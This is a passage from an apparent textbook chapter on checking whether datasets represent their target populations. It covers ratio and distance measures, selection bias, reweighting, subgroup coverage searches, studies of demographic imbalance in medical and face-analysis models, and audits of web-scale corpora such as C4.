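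The representation ratio is a simple way to report each comparison. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) defines it as a group's share of the data divided by its share of the benchmark. In the diabetes file it is 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25 for urban patients and 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 for rural ones. Ratios in genetics are far more extreme. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) reports that people of European ancestry made up 87.0% of participants in studies that search the genome for links to diseases and traits, but only 9.0% of the world's population, a ratio of 9.7. For people of African ancestry, the shares were 1.1% and 15.5%, a ratio of 0.07. The same volunteer can be counted once for every study that used their data, so heavily used European collections probably inflate the 87.0% figure.

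The imaging paper describes a group as over- or under-represented only relative to a named benchmark. This is good practice because a dataset with too few rural patients for one region can have too many for another.

### Measuring the difference

Ratios describe one group each. To summarise a whole characteristic in one number, the team can use total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is group i's share of the dataset and qᵢ its share of the population. For the diabetes file, it is ½ × (|0.75 − 0.60| + |0.25 − 0.40|) = 0.15. In other words, 15% of the records, or 3,000, would have to come from rural patients instead of urban ones for the file to match the region. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the dataset and the population have no group in common.

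Many people use the chi-squared test instead, with the same formula as in the check for suspicious last digits. If the file matched the region, the team would expect 12,000 urban and 8,000 rural patients, so

χ² = (15,000 − 12,000)² / 12,000 + (5,000 − 8,000)² / 8,000 = 750 + 1,125 = 1,875

Random sampling from the region would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the difference, as almost everyone would have expected.

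As with Little's test, trivial differences become statistically significant in a large file. If 61% of the 20,000 patients were urban, χ² would be 8.3, a value that random sampling would reach or exceed only about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004). A report could correctly call this difference highly significant, although a one-point gap would rarely matter to the clinics. With 200 records, the same gap would give a χ² of only 0.08, which is far from significant. Because the test shows only whether chance is a plausible explanation, the distance is needed to show how large the difference is.

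Comparing one characteristic at a time can miss large differences. Suppose the supplier offers a second file in which 60% of patients are urban and 30% are 65 or older, exactly the same shares as in the region.

| Group | Region | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, under 65 | 45% | 33% |
| Urban, 65 or older | 15% | 27% |
| Rural, under 65 | 25% | 37% |
| Rural, 65 or older | 15% | 3% |

The distance is 0 for place and 0 for age, but 0.24 for the two together. Older rural people make up 15% of the region but only 3% of the file. To check combinations like this, the team needs a benchmark that includes them. Published census tables may not include them, which is one reason van Alten and colleagues used anonymised individual census records.

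### The Global Representativeness Index

In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) score a survey's representativeness as 1 − total variation distance, so the diabetes file would score 0.85 on place of residence. They supply population figures from the United Nations and the Pew Research Center for combinations such as country, gender and age, and suggest using the index on machine-learning datasets too. The library has only global benchmarks, so the diabetes team would have to add the region's figures itself.

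One measure of representativeness was tested on Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI that had run seven times, with about 1,000 people from around 60 countries each time. The survey scored 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent, but only 0.33 to 0.36 on country, gender and age together.

The survey's score is low partly because the benchmark has 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age, and 1,000 people can't fill them all in the right proportions. In simulations, even a perfectly planned sample of 1,000 scored 0.79, and one of 100 scored 0.43. The survey achieved about 43% of the maximum possible score for its size. Hadfield and Konya label scores above 0.8 "excellent" and those below 0.4 "poor", so even the best possible sample of 1,000 would miss the top label. A score on fine combinations therefore means little without the maximum possible score for that number of records.

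The index also depends on the age of the benchmark and the choice of groups. Its figures on religion date from 2010, and it sorts people into six age brackets, so it can't detect a shortage of the oldest people within a bracket. A high score doesn't show that the people in each group are typical of that group, either. For example, the rural patients in the diabetes file could be the ones who live closest to a hospital.

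### How people got into the dataset

In early 2021, a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week from US adults on whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey with official counts of first doses. By mid-May, the survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses was 14 points too high, while an Axios-Ipsos panel with about 1,000 was off by 4.2 points. The panel's organisers had recruited people by post and given tablets and internet access to those without internet at home.

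Bradley and colleagues explain the errors with an exact formula:

error in the average = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of records, and σ is the standard deviation of the value in the population. The term ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the dataset. Simple random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero.

Without random sampling, even a tiny correlation between being in a dataset and having the outcome can noticeably bias the dataset's rate. Suppose a region has a million adults, of whom 8% will develop diabetes. Those who will develop it each have a 3% chance of being in a file of about 20,000 people, perhaps because they see doctors more often, while everyone else has a 1.9% chance. The correlation is only about 0.02. But the error is the correlation multiplied by the square root of the ratio of people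 outside the file to people in it, which is 7, and by the outcome's standard deviation, which is 0.27. The file's diabetes rate is therefore about 12%, roughly 4 percentage points too high.

In April 2021, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. Becker and colleagues count the number of records as part of representativeness, but here the huge number of records mainly gave a wrong estimate a very narrow margin of error.

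Knowing how people entered a dataset also helps to predict the direction of its bias. UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people, and 5.5% took part. Of these participants, 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the matching census population. Older participants reported slightly better health than younger ones, the opposite of the pattern in the census. Patient records can instead overrepresent sick people, because people who feel well have less reason to visit a clinic.

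Some digital data come from an unknown population. Chiolero gives the example of web searches about cancer, which tend to rise and fall with the number of cases. The searches may reflect public worry as much as illness, and the mix of people who use a search engine changes over time. A team can't compare such data with a census until it knows who produced them.

The diabetes team asks both hospital networks its earlier question about excluded patients. It also asks how many were excluded and whether any had refused to share their records. If one network took its patients from a specialist clinic, the file would contain too many people at high risk, even if the numbers of urban and rural patients were right.

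### Reweighting and what it costs

If the file has the wrong proportions, the team can weight each record by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the file. Urban patients get a weight of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 and rural patients get 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6, so an error on a rural patient counts twice as much in training as an error on an urban patient. Most training software accepts such weights.

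Weights also correct averages. In the earlier example of a model that does worse on rural patients, they would lower the test score from 85% to 82%, the score the clinics would see in the region.

The cost is precision, because the weighted result depends more heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen records that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = n / Σ (qᵢ² / pᵢ)

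For the diabetes file, the sum is 0.60² / 0.75 + 0.40² / 0.25 = 1.12, so the 20,000 records are worth about 17,900, a small loss. If the team first dropped every patient without a blood-sugar reading, the file would be only 17.7% rural, each rural record would need a weight of about 2.3, and the sum would rise to 1.34. The remaining 16,400 records would be worth about 12,200, so dropping incomplete records would lose far more than the first mismatch did.

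Having too few people from a small group reduces the effective sample size more than having too many by the same margin. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population. If it makes up 1% of a file of 20,000 people, the effective sample size after weighting the file to match the population is about 17,200. If it makes up 9%, the effective size is about 19,600. The total variation distance is 0.04 in both cases.

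Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend reporting the effective sample size along with their index. Each round of Global Dialogues surveyed roughly 1,000 people, but the effective sample size for country, gender and age averaged 189. For country and urban or rural residence it was only 96, because online surveys reach few rural people. The World Values Survey, which interviews far more people in fewer countries, had a lower index of 0.20 but an effective sample size of about 5,700.

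Weighting worked well in UK Biobank but greatly reduced the effective sample size. Van Alten and colleagues based the weights on ten characteristics, including age, education, home ownership and self-reported health. The weights removed, on average, 87% of the bias in one set of relationships between such characteristics, but the effective sample size fell to 32% of the original, or about 157,000 people. The 87% is partly a result of testing the weights on the same characteristics used to build them. When the researchers left out the two characteristics in each comparison and built the weights from the rest, the bias fell by about 69%. That figure is a better guide to how weights would perform on something no census records, such as a blood test.

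A weighted sample can still differ greatly from the population on a characteristic left out of the weights. The Facebook survey's weights accounted for age and gender but not education or race. People with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of US adults, and they were less likely to have been vaccinated. The Census Bureau did weight its survey by education and race, but its estimate of vaccine uptake was still 14 points too high, so people who answered must have differed from those who didn't in other ways too.

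Weights can't make up for cases that nobody collected. If a group is absent from the file, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. If it makes up 3% of the region and the file contains four of its members, each would get a weight of 150, and one wrong label would have as much influence as 150 ordinary records. The team can merge the group with a similar one, which assumes that the two behave alike, or collect more data. A group with many records can also be missing important cases. If the file's rural patients all live near a hospital, a weight of 1.6 increases their influence but adds no information about rural patients who live two hours away.

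### Operating conditions

When the target population consists of situations rather than people, the data have to match the conditions in which the system will work. Even a medical dataset has to match the measuring equipment, as well as the patients, of the clinics that will use the system.

Aviation has gone further than most fields in writing down such requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system should work safely. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) describes how EASA's guidance applies this to data. Under objective DA-04, developers should specify how complete and representative the data must be. Under DM-07-2, they should check that the data follow the distribution set for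 the operating conditions, and under DM-08, they should confirm that the test data cover the whole domain. The guidance suggests statistical tests such as chi-squared but sets no numerical limits.

No complete record of near-collisions exists, so Stefani and colleagues rank the sources developers can use to estimate a target distribution. Developers should use real flight records if they exist, then simulations known to be realistic, then physical reasoning, and then expert judgement. They should write down which they used and why.

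In a trial of the method on 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters between aircraft, the chi-squared test rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly, because the sample was so large. Two measures of the size of the mismatch replaced the test. Cramér's V is √(χ² / n), which removes the effect of the number of records, n. Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), where qᵢ and pᵢ are the proportions of cases in range i in the target and the dataset. It grows quickly when the dataset has almost no cases in a range where the target has many.

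The difference in altitude between the two aircraft shows that a dataset can cover most of a variable's range and still match the target distribution poorly. The simulations spanned 93% of the permitted range, but most encounters were within 500 feet, while the target was spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The divergence was 1.04, far above the 0.5 threshold for a fail. A poor match can also mean that the target is wrong. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was part of the problem, since real encounters also cluster at small differences in altitude.

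Labels for such scores deserve some suspicion. Applied to the urban and rural shares in the diabetes file, the published scales disagree completely.

| Measure | Result | Label on its authors' scale |
|---|---|---|
| Global Representativeness Index | 0.85 | Excellent |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.05 | Good |
| Cramér's V | 0.31 | Poor |

All three labels describe the same 15-point gap. The team should base its own limit on how a gap of a given size would affect the clinics' decisions.

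Stefani and colleagues compare one condition at a time with its target. A dataset could therefore contain every distance and every angle of approach in the right proportions, but no aircraft approaching from behind at close range. Their separate completeness check covers pairs of conditions and would catch that gap, but they don't treat the full joint distribution. Checking pairs could still miss a dangerous combination of three conditions, such as a close, fast, descending aircraft. No dataset can include every combination of many conditions, so engineers have to identify the dangerous ones and look for those directly.

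### When nobody recorded the group

These comparisons are possible only if the file shows who belongs to which group. Even well-known datasets often lack this information. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares four large collections of chest X-rays and lists no age or sex for one of them, MIMIC-CXR. HAM10000 doesn't record skin type. If the diabetes file has no column for ethnicity, which is linked to the risk of the disease, the team has three ways to fill it in.

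The team can have the hospitals ask patients for the missing information. For ethnicity this is usually the best evidence, because ethnicity depends largely on how people describe themselves. But some patients will have died or moved, and others will refuse because they distrust the purpose. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so the new column needs the same checks for missing values as any other. The hospitals should also use the census's categories so that the team can compare the answers with the census.

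Linking means finding the same patients in another source that already has the information, such as a hospital's registration system. It takes less of the patients' time, but a mistyped date of birth can join the records of two different people, and patients who have changed their name or address are harder to match. If these problems are more common in one group, the linked records will under-represent it. Patients may also object that they gave the information for their care, not for a company's model, and the law may restrict its use.

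The cheapest method is to infer group membership from a proxy, such as a surname, postcode or photograph. Its errors can be hard to notice because they may cancel out in the totals. For example, if a proxy correctly identifies 90% of a group of 5,000 patients but wrongly includes 5% of the other 15,000, the count would be 5,250, or 26% of all patients instead of 25%. The total would be nearly right, but 750 of the people counted, one in seven, wouldn't belong to the group. If a model were right about 70% of the true members and 90% of everyone else, the measured gap in accuracy would shrink from 20 points to about 16, provided that the proxy's errors were unrelated to the model's.

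Some proxies fail for reasons only a specialist would expect. Skin cancers in people with darker skin often appear on the palms or soles, which are lighter. Morales-Forero and colleagues point out that a close-up of a cancer there doesn't show the patient's usual skin tone, so software that estimated skin type from the images would make most of its mistakes on people with darker skin, the group the team wanted to find.

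Even an accurate proxy can raise objections. People may not want a company to guess their ethnicity, and the guess can stay on file after it is no longer needed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* proposes that ethics reviewers check whether proxies and descriptions of groups still represent people truthfully at the time of use, not only at collection. It adds that a transparent labelling process can't make up for a lack of permission.

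The team may not need to know each patient's ethnicity. If the hospitals record it, they can send totals for their extracts, which the team can compare with the census. But totals can't show how well the model works for each group. To measure that, the team could recruit a smaller test group and ask its members their ethnicity. Morales-Forero and colleagues did something similar for skin cancer, recording skin type for 167 images from Bogotá. Those images were enough to reveal a difference that nobody could have measured in HAM10000.

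## Checking that each group has enough data, and what imbalance does to a model

The diabetes file covers 20,000 patients, but selecting on just three characteristics, rural women over 75, leaves 150, of whom 12 developed diabetes. Matching the region's proportions would hardly help. If the file were 40% rural instead of 25%, with the same mix of rural patients, it would have about 240 of these women and 19 cases. The team therefore has to check coverage separately from proportions.

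Groups shrink quickly because the numbers of categories multiply. Place of residence (2), sex (2), age band (6), smoking status (3) and high blood pressure (2) make 144 combinations. On average, each would have 139 patients and 11 cases of diabetes. Patients cluster in the common combinations, so many groups would have far fewer.

### How many cases a test needs

The clinics need to know the model's detection rate, which is the share of people it flags among those who later develop diabetes. If the team keeps a random 20% of the records for testing, the test set will include about two of the 12 older rural women with diabetes. With two, the measured rate for this group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if the model flags both, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%.

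For larger numbers, the Wald formula from the label audit gives a rough margin of error if the detection rate replaces the error rate and the number of cases replaces the number of charts. The table assumes that the detection rate is 90% and that 8% of the group develop diabetes.

| Cases in the test | Margin of error | Records of older rural women needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Too few to estimate | about 30 |
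| 12 | 17 points | 150 |
| 30 | 11 points | 375 |
| 300 | 3 points | 3,750 |

The team can increase the number of test cases from two to 12 without new data by testing on each fifth of the file in turn, as in confident learning. A margin of 17 points is still too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

According to *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), medical imaging test sets often contain only a few dozen images for a given combination of sex and age in a minority group. The confidence intervals are then wider than the bias the test is supposed to detect.

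### Searching for groups with too few records

A dozen columns have too many combinations to check by hand. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents algorithms that search for combinations with too few records. The user chooses the columns that matter, sorts continuous values such as age into bands, and sets the minimum number of records. The paper mentions a rule of thumb of about 30, and a textbook's advice to have 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup.

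The algorithms report only the broadest groups that have too few records. If the diabetes file had 25 patients over 90, then women over 90 and rural smokers over 90 would also be below 30, and listing them all would make the main finding harder to see. A group therefore appears in the results only if it has too few records and removing any one of its characteristics would give a group with enough.

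Even finding these is a lot of work. With 15 yes-or-no columns, each column can be "yes", "no" or unspecified, which makes 3¹⁵ or about 14 million possible groups. Each of the three algorithms skips most of them in a different way.

- The top-down search starts with the whole file and adds one characteristic at a time. When a group falls below the minimum, every narrower group inside it must be too small as well, so the search goes no further in that direction.
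- The bottom-up search counts the most specific combinations once, then adds the counts together to get those of broader groups. When a group reaches the minimum, every broader group that contains it must reach it too.
- DeepDiver, the third algorithm, adds characteristics until it reaches a group that is too small, then removes them until it finds the broadest group that is still too small. It can then rule out everything broader and everything narrower than that group, and looks elsewhere.

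The top-down search is fast when the gaps are in broad groups, and the bottom-up search is fast when they are in narrow ones. DeepDiver generally did at least as well as either. On a million Airbnb listings, all three finished within two minutes for up to 17 columns, while counting every group didn't finish within the time limit. DeepDiver handled 35 columns in about 10 seconds when it checked only single characteristics and pairs. No algorithm can be fast on every file, because the number of gaps can grow exponentially with the number of columns.

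Someone who knows the subject has to go through the results and discard impossible combinations, such as pregnant men. The remaining gaps may still be too many to fill. With a minimum of 50 records per group, a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 columns had several thousand gaps, though fewer than 40 of them were combinations of just two characteristics. Asudeh and colleagues therefore suggest covering every group defined by no more than a chosen number of characteristics. To plan the extra collection, their method repeatedly picks the kind of record that would fill the most remaining gaps. One record can count towards several groups, as an older rural smoker does.

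COMPAS, a file of 6,889 US criminal defendants, had 65 gaps across sex, age, race and marital status, even with a minimum of only 10 records per group. It included two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended more than once, so a model could easily learn that all widowed Hispanic people reoffend.

To see how leaving out a group affects a model, Asudeh and colleagues trained a decision tree without any of the 100 Hispanic women in the dataset. It classified 76% of all test defendants correctly, but fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women among them. Accuracy for these women rose as the researchers added 20, 40, 60 and then 80 of the other Hispanic women to the training data, while overall accuracy did not change. The improvement slowed at around 40 women, which they take as support for the rule of thumb, but this support is weak because an accuracy measured on 20 people has a margin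 of error of about 20 percentage points.

The search leaves out the label column, which is a serious limitation when the outcome is rare. The 150 older rural women easily pass the minimum of 30 records, but only 12 of them developed diabetes. The team should run the search again on only the 1,600 patients who developed diabetes, where this group falls below the minimum.

It also can't find a group that no column describes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model showed only slight differences between groups defined by the recorded information. The study then looked for further groups by clustering the images by features that a separate AI model had extracted. A specialist would still have to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

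### Early evidence from faces and chest X-rays

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that combined groups matter. It tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Buolamwini and Gebru made their own test set because about 80% of the people in one existing set and about 86% in another had lighter skin. The table shows the share of each group that the systems got wrong.

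| System | Everyone | All women | All darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Checking sex and skin type separately would have revealed a problem but understated it. To test whether poorer photographs from some parliaments were to blame, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The systems still misclassified between 24% and 36% of darker-skinned women. The companies hadn't disclosed their training data, so the study couldn't show that a shortage of darker-skinned women in it caused the errors.

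The companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and that overall error had fallen too. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. These figures describe systems from 2017 and 2018, but they show that the companies in the first audit could reduce the gap quickly once someone had measured it.

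To isolate the effect of imbalance, researchers have to vary the make-up of the training data and keep everything else the same. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to build training sets of equal size in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women. The male and female images included the same number of cases of each of 14 diseases, so differences in how common the diseases were couldn't explain the results. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and tested each model on men and women separately.

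Models trained only on men did worse on women, and models trained only on women did worse on men. With a 25/75 split, average performance on the smaller group was still significantly lower than with an even split. But on this task, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as a model trained only on that sex, even though it had trained on half as many images of that sex. The pattern was the same with two other kinds of network and with a second X-ray collection.

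### How error falls as a group grows

In *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021), the effect of group size takes the form of an equation. If m is the number of training records from a group and n is the number from all groups together, the model's error on the group is roughly

error ≈ σ² × m^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Only the group's own records can reduce the first term of the error. Additional records from any group reduce the second, and δ remains however much data the team collects. The constants can differ between groups. If p is 0.5, the first term halves each time the group's records quadruple, so the first few hundred records help far more than later ones.

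Rolf and colleagues fitted the equation to five datasets. In a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the error on each group depended almost entirely on the number of images from that group. In book reviews, records from online courses and US census data, the total number of records also had a large influence. In a collection of skin images, images from patients aged 55 and over improved results for younger patients, but younger patients' images had little effect on results for the older group.

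The equation also gives the mix that minimises average error over the whole population. If γ is a group's share of the population and p is the same for every group, the group's best share of the training data is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)). Suppose older rural women are 1.2% of the people the diabetes model will serve, p is 0.5 and σ is equal for everyone. Their best share is then 0.012^(2/3) / (0.012^(2/3) + 0.988^(2/3)), or about 5%. In a file of 20,000, that would be about 1,000 women instead of 240. Even a team interested only in average performance therefore has reason not to neglect small groups.

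The formula is less useful for choosing an exact number. Rolf and colleagues took ten pilot samples of book reviews, each with 2,500 reviews from each of two genres. They used each pilot to plan a larger collection that would minimise the error on the worse-served genre. On average, the plans worked better than collecting equal numbers from each genre or matching the population's proportions, and overall error was no higher. But for a collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on the pilot.

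In all five datasets, average error changed little across a wide middle range of mixes, but in two of them it rose sharply when a group's share became very small. Errors on individual groups varied much more, so a team that watches only the average may not notice a poor mix.

### False alarms and missed cancers on darker skin

Morales-Forero and colleagues tested their five skin-cancer models on 107 images of lighter skin and 58 of darker skin. Their best model's results show why differences between groups must be interpreted carefully.

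| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant images in the test | 79 of 107 | 19 of 58 |
| Detection rate | 89% (70 of 79) | 79% (15 of 19) |
| Benign images correctly cleared | 71% (20 of 28) | 59% (23 of 39) |
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 90% (70 of 78) | 48% (15 of 31) |

The main result is the 41-point gap in precision, which was similarly large for the other four models. But precision depends on how common cancer is in the test images. If the model had had the same detection and false-alarm rates on darker skin as on lighter skin, its precision on darker skin would still have been only about 60%, because most of the darker-skin images were benign. This difference in how common cancer was accounts for roughly 30 of the 41 points.

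Low precision means too many false alarms. Morales-Forero and colleagues interpret it as a danger that the models will call cancers benign, but missed cancers show up in the detection rate. The gap in detection rate between darker and lighter skin was 10 points and not statistically significant, and one of the other models detected a larger share of cancers on darker skin. With 19 cancers in the darker-skin group, the 95% interval for the best model's detection rate runs from 57% to 91%, which is too wide to establish or rule out a serious failure to detect cancer on darker skin.

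### Is balance necessary, or enough?

A model can perform worse for one group even when every group has the same number of records. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) cites a model trained on brain scans from equal numbers of women and men that detected Alzheimer's disease markedly better in women. The disease may be harder to recognise in one group, or one clinic may have a worse scanner. In the diabetes file, 11% of rural labels are wrong compared with 3% of urban ones, and adding rural records with the same errors would reinforce the model's mistakes.

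A group with less data does not always get worse results. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tested models that write text about chest X-rays. In one of its datasets, White patients had the most images, but no baseline model did best on them. Results were almost always best for Black patients, who had fewer than half as many images.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict when a group's share of the training data makes a difference. They took models already trained on a random sample of a dataset and trained them further on fixed-size sets in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training left that source out.

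The best predictor of these differences was how differently the model represented the two groups internally. Three common explanations did worse, since the groups that benefited from a larger share weren't consistently the ones that had been rare in the original training, the ones on which the model had done badly, or the ones with an unusual proportion of positive cases. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction, and Alloula and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the two groups' numbers among images with the same label. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, and retraining changes only the model's final step, then changing the mix alters accuracy on either group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and a one-point change in overall accuracy, accuracy on either group can change by at most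 five points.

They then applied this to two large radiology models. Balancing the data used for further training by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the angle or type of X-ray raised average accuracy across the groups by two or three points. A team with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect images from more kinds of equipment.

The experiments differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier X-ray study. Larrazabal and colleagues started with a network trained on everyday photographs, so their male-only models had never trained on a woman's X-ray. In their main experiments, Alloula and colleagues used models that had already trained on both groups. When they trained models from scratch instead, the effects were much larger. A group's share of the data probably matters most when the model has had little other training on that group,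 so it is likely to matter for the diabetes team, which is training a new model on one file.

Too few records can also hide the harm, which is the main reply to the sceptics. Suppose the diabetes model detects 90% of cases overall but only 60% among older rural women. If the test included only two cases from this group, the model would still find both 36% of the time (0.6²), and the team would report a perfect score for the group. With 30 cases, it would find about 18 instead of the expected 27, a gap that would be hard to miss. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" is reassuring only if the test had enough cases to detect a difference that matters.

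The team needs enough test cases from each group to find out whether balance in the training data matters for a particular model. Alloula and colleagues' measure doesn't remove this need, because it tends to overestimate the distance when a group is small. Alloula and colleagues also warn that people could misuse their findings to justify spending nothing on data from marginalised groups, and that a result for "white" and "non-white" patients may not hold for more specific groups.

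### Remedies and their limits

| Remedy | What it can improve | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more records | Training and testing | Labels that record the wrong thing |
| Oversample or reweight | The group's influence in training | The shortage of different people to learn from and test on |
| Train a separate model | Predictions for a group in which the disease follows different rules | The shortage of records, which it makes worse |
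| Generate synthetic records | Gaps in training data | Uncertainty about how the model does on real patients |
| Restrict the use | Harm from predictions that nobody could test | The lack of a tool for the people left out |

Collecting more data is the only one of these options that adds real patients. It costs money, and Rolf and colleagues note that it can burden a group with surveillance or bypass people's consent.

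Oversampling repeats a group's records so that they count for more. About ten of the 12 older rural women with diabetes would be in the training data, and copying each record 20 times still gives the model only ten women to learn from. The team has to split the file before copying, or the same woman could appear in both training and test data. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting helped most when a group's share was tiny, had little effect on two datasets and made results worse on another. On images, training the model to reduce its error on whichever group was doing worst was more effective. Neither method helped as much as having a suitable mix of data.

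A separate model for older rural women would have about 120 training records. It would lose the benefit of everyone else's data (the second term in the equation), even though the relation between blood sugar and diabetes is probably similar across groups. A shared model can learn that relation from all the patients, so it needs the group's own records only to learn how the group differs. Separate models are more realistic for large groups, such as the 5,000 rural patients.

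A generator of synthetic images has the fewest real examples to learn from when a combination is rare. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) warns that if the images for a group are less realistic, training on them can bring back or even increase the disparity they were meant to remove. Similarly, a synthetic test set can give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong detection rate.

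For the diabetes file, the team asks both hospital networks for more rural women over 75 who developed diabetes, from earlier years or from clinics that the extracts left out. The detection rate depends only on cases, so 30 such women would be enough for a margin of 11 points, and the team wouldn't need all 375 records. It has to leave these women out when it calculates precision, because the extra cases would inflate the result. If the networks can't find them, the team will exclude rural women over 75 from the intended use, and the clinics will keep deciding without the model which women in that group to invite for a blood test.

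## Checking web-scale collections that nobody can read in full

The diabetes team could write to two hospital networks, compare its file with a census and have reviewers read 400 charts. A team that wants to train a language model or an image generator usually starts from a web-scale corpus, a collection of text, images or other media that software has gathered from the internet and that is too large to read in full. Many of these corpora come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. C4, an English corpus made from the archive's April 2019 snapshot, has 365 million documents and about 156 billion tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). Someone who read 250 tokens a minute without a break would need about 1,200 years to read C4.

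A web corpus differs from smaller datasets in more than size. It has no list of sources, because the text comes from millions of sites whose owners often didn't write it. It also has no defined population to compare it with and no expected set of values, so nobody can count the missing ones. The team has to rely on incomplete substitutes for all three.

### Counts by domain, place, date and language

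Counting where the pages came from takes the least work of any substitute for reading them. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this for C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that the website with the most text was patents.google.com. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those were probably machine translations, which few people would have expected in a corpus of natural English.

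The ranking of sources depends on whether you count tokens or pages. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran 16 analyses on ten corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* When they counted pages, C4's largest source was the *New York Times*, with less than 0.05% of its pages. Other corpora are more concentrated. About 6% of the entries in LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions, came from one domain that delivers pictures for online shops.

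The domain in an image's address may not identify the image's owner. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that collections usually keep the address of the image file but not that of the page that showed it. The file is often stored on a delivery network that serves thousands of unrelated sites.

Counts by place and date rely on rough proxies. In a sample of 175,000 C4 pages, Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria had 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so these figures probably undercount pages from India and Nigeria. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's date from when the Internet Archive first recorded it. The archive had no record of about a third of the pages, and 92% of the rest were first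 recorded between 2011 and 2019.

The amount of text varies even more by language. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, roughly the length of half a dozen novels.

### Licences and withdrawn consent

Most web pages have no licence, so counting them by licence is of little use. Site owners express their wishes in terms of service and in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers (programs that collect pages) should stay away from which parts of a site.

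In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, which also ran the licence audit described earlier, examined how these wishes had changed. It took the 2,000 largest domains in each of three corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) and a random 10,000 from the domains that all three share, then retrieved monthly copies of their robots.txt files and terms from January 2016 to April 2024. The table shows the share of tokens from sites that completely blocked at least one of the main AI or archiving organisations.

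| Part of the corpora | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | about 1% | 5% to 7% |
| Largest domains | under 3% | 20% to 33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

A site counts as restricted here even if it blocks only one company. Among C4's largest domains, sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, while sites with 13.3% blocked Common Crawl. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4's tokens in some way. They were stricter than the robots.txt files and often contradicted them.

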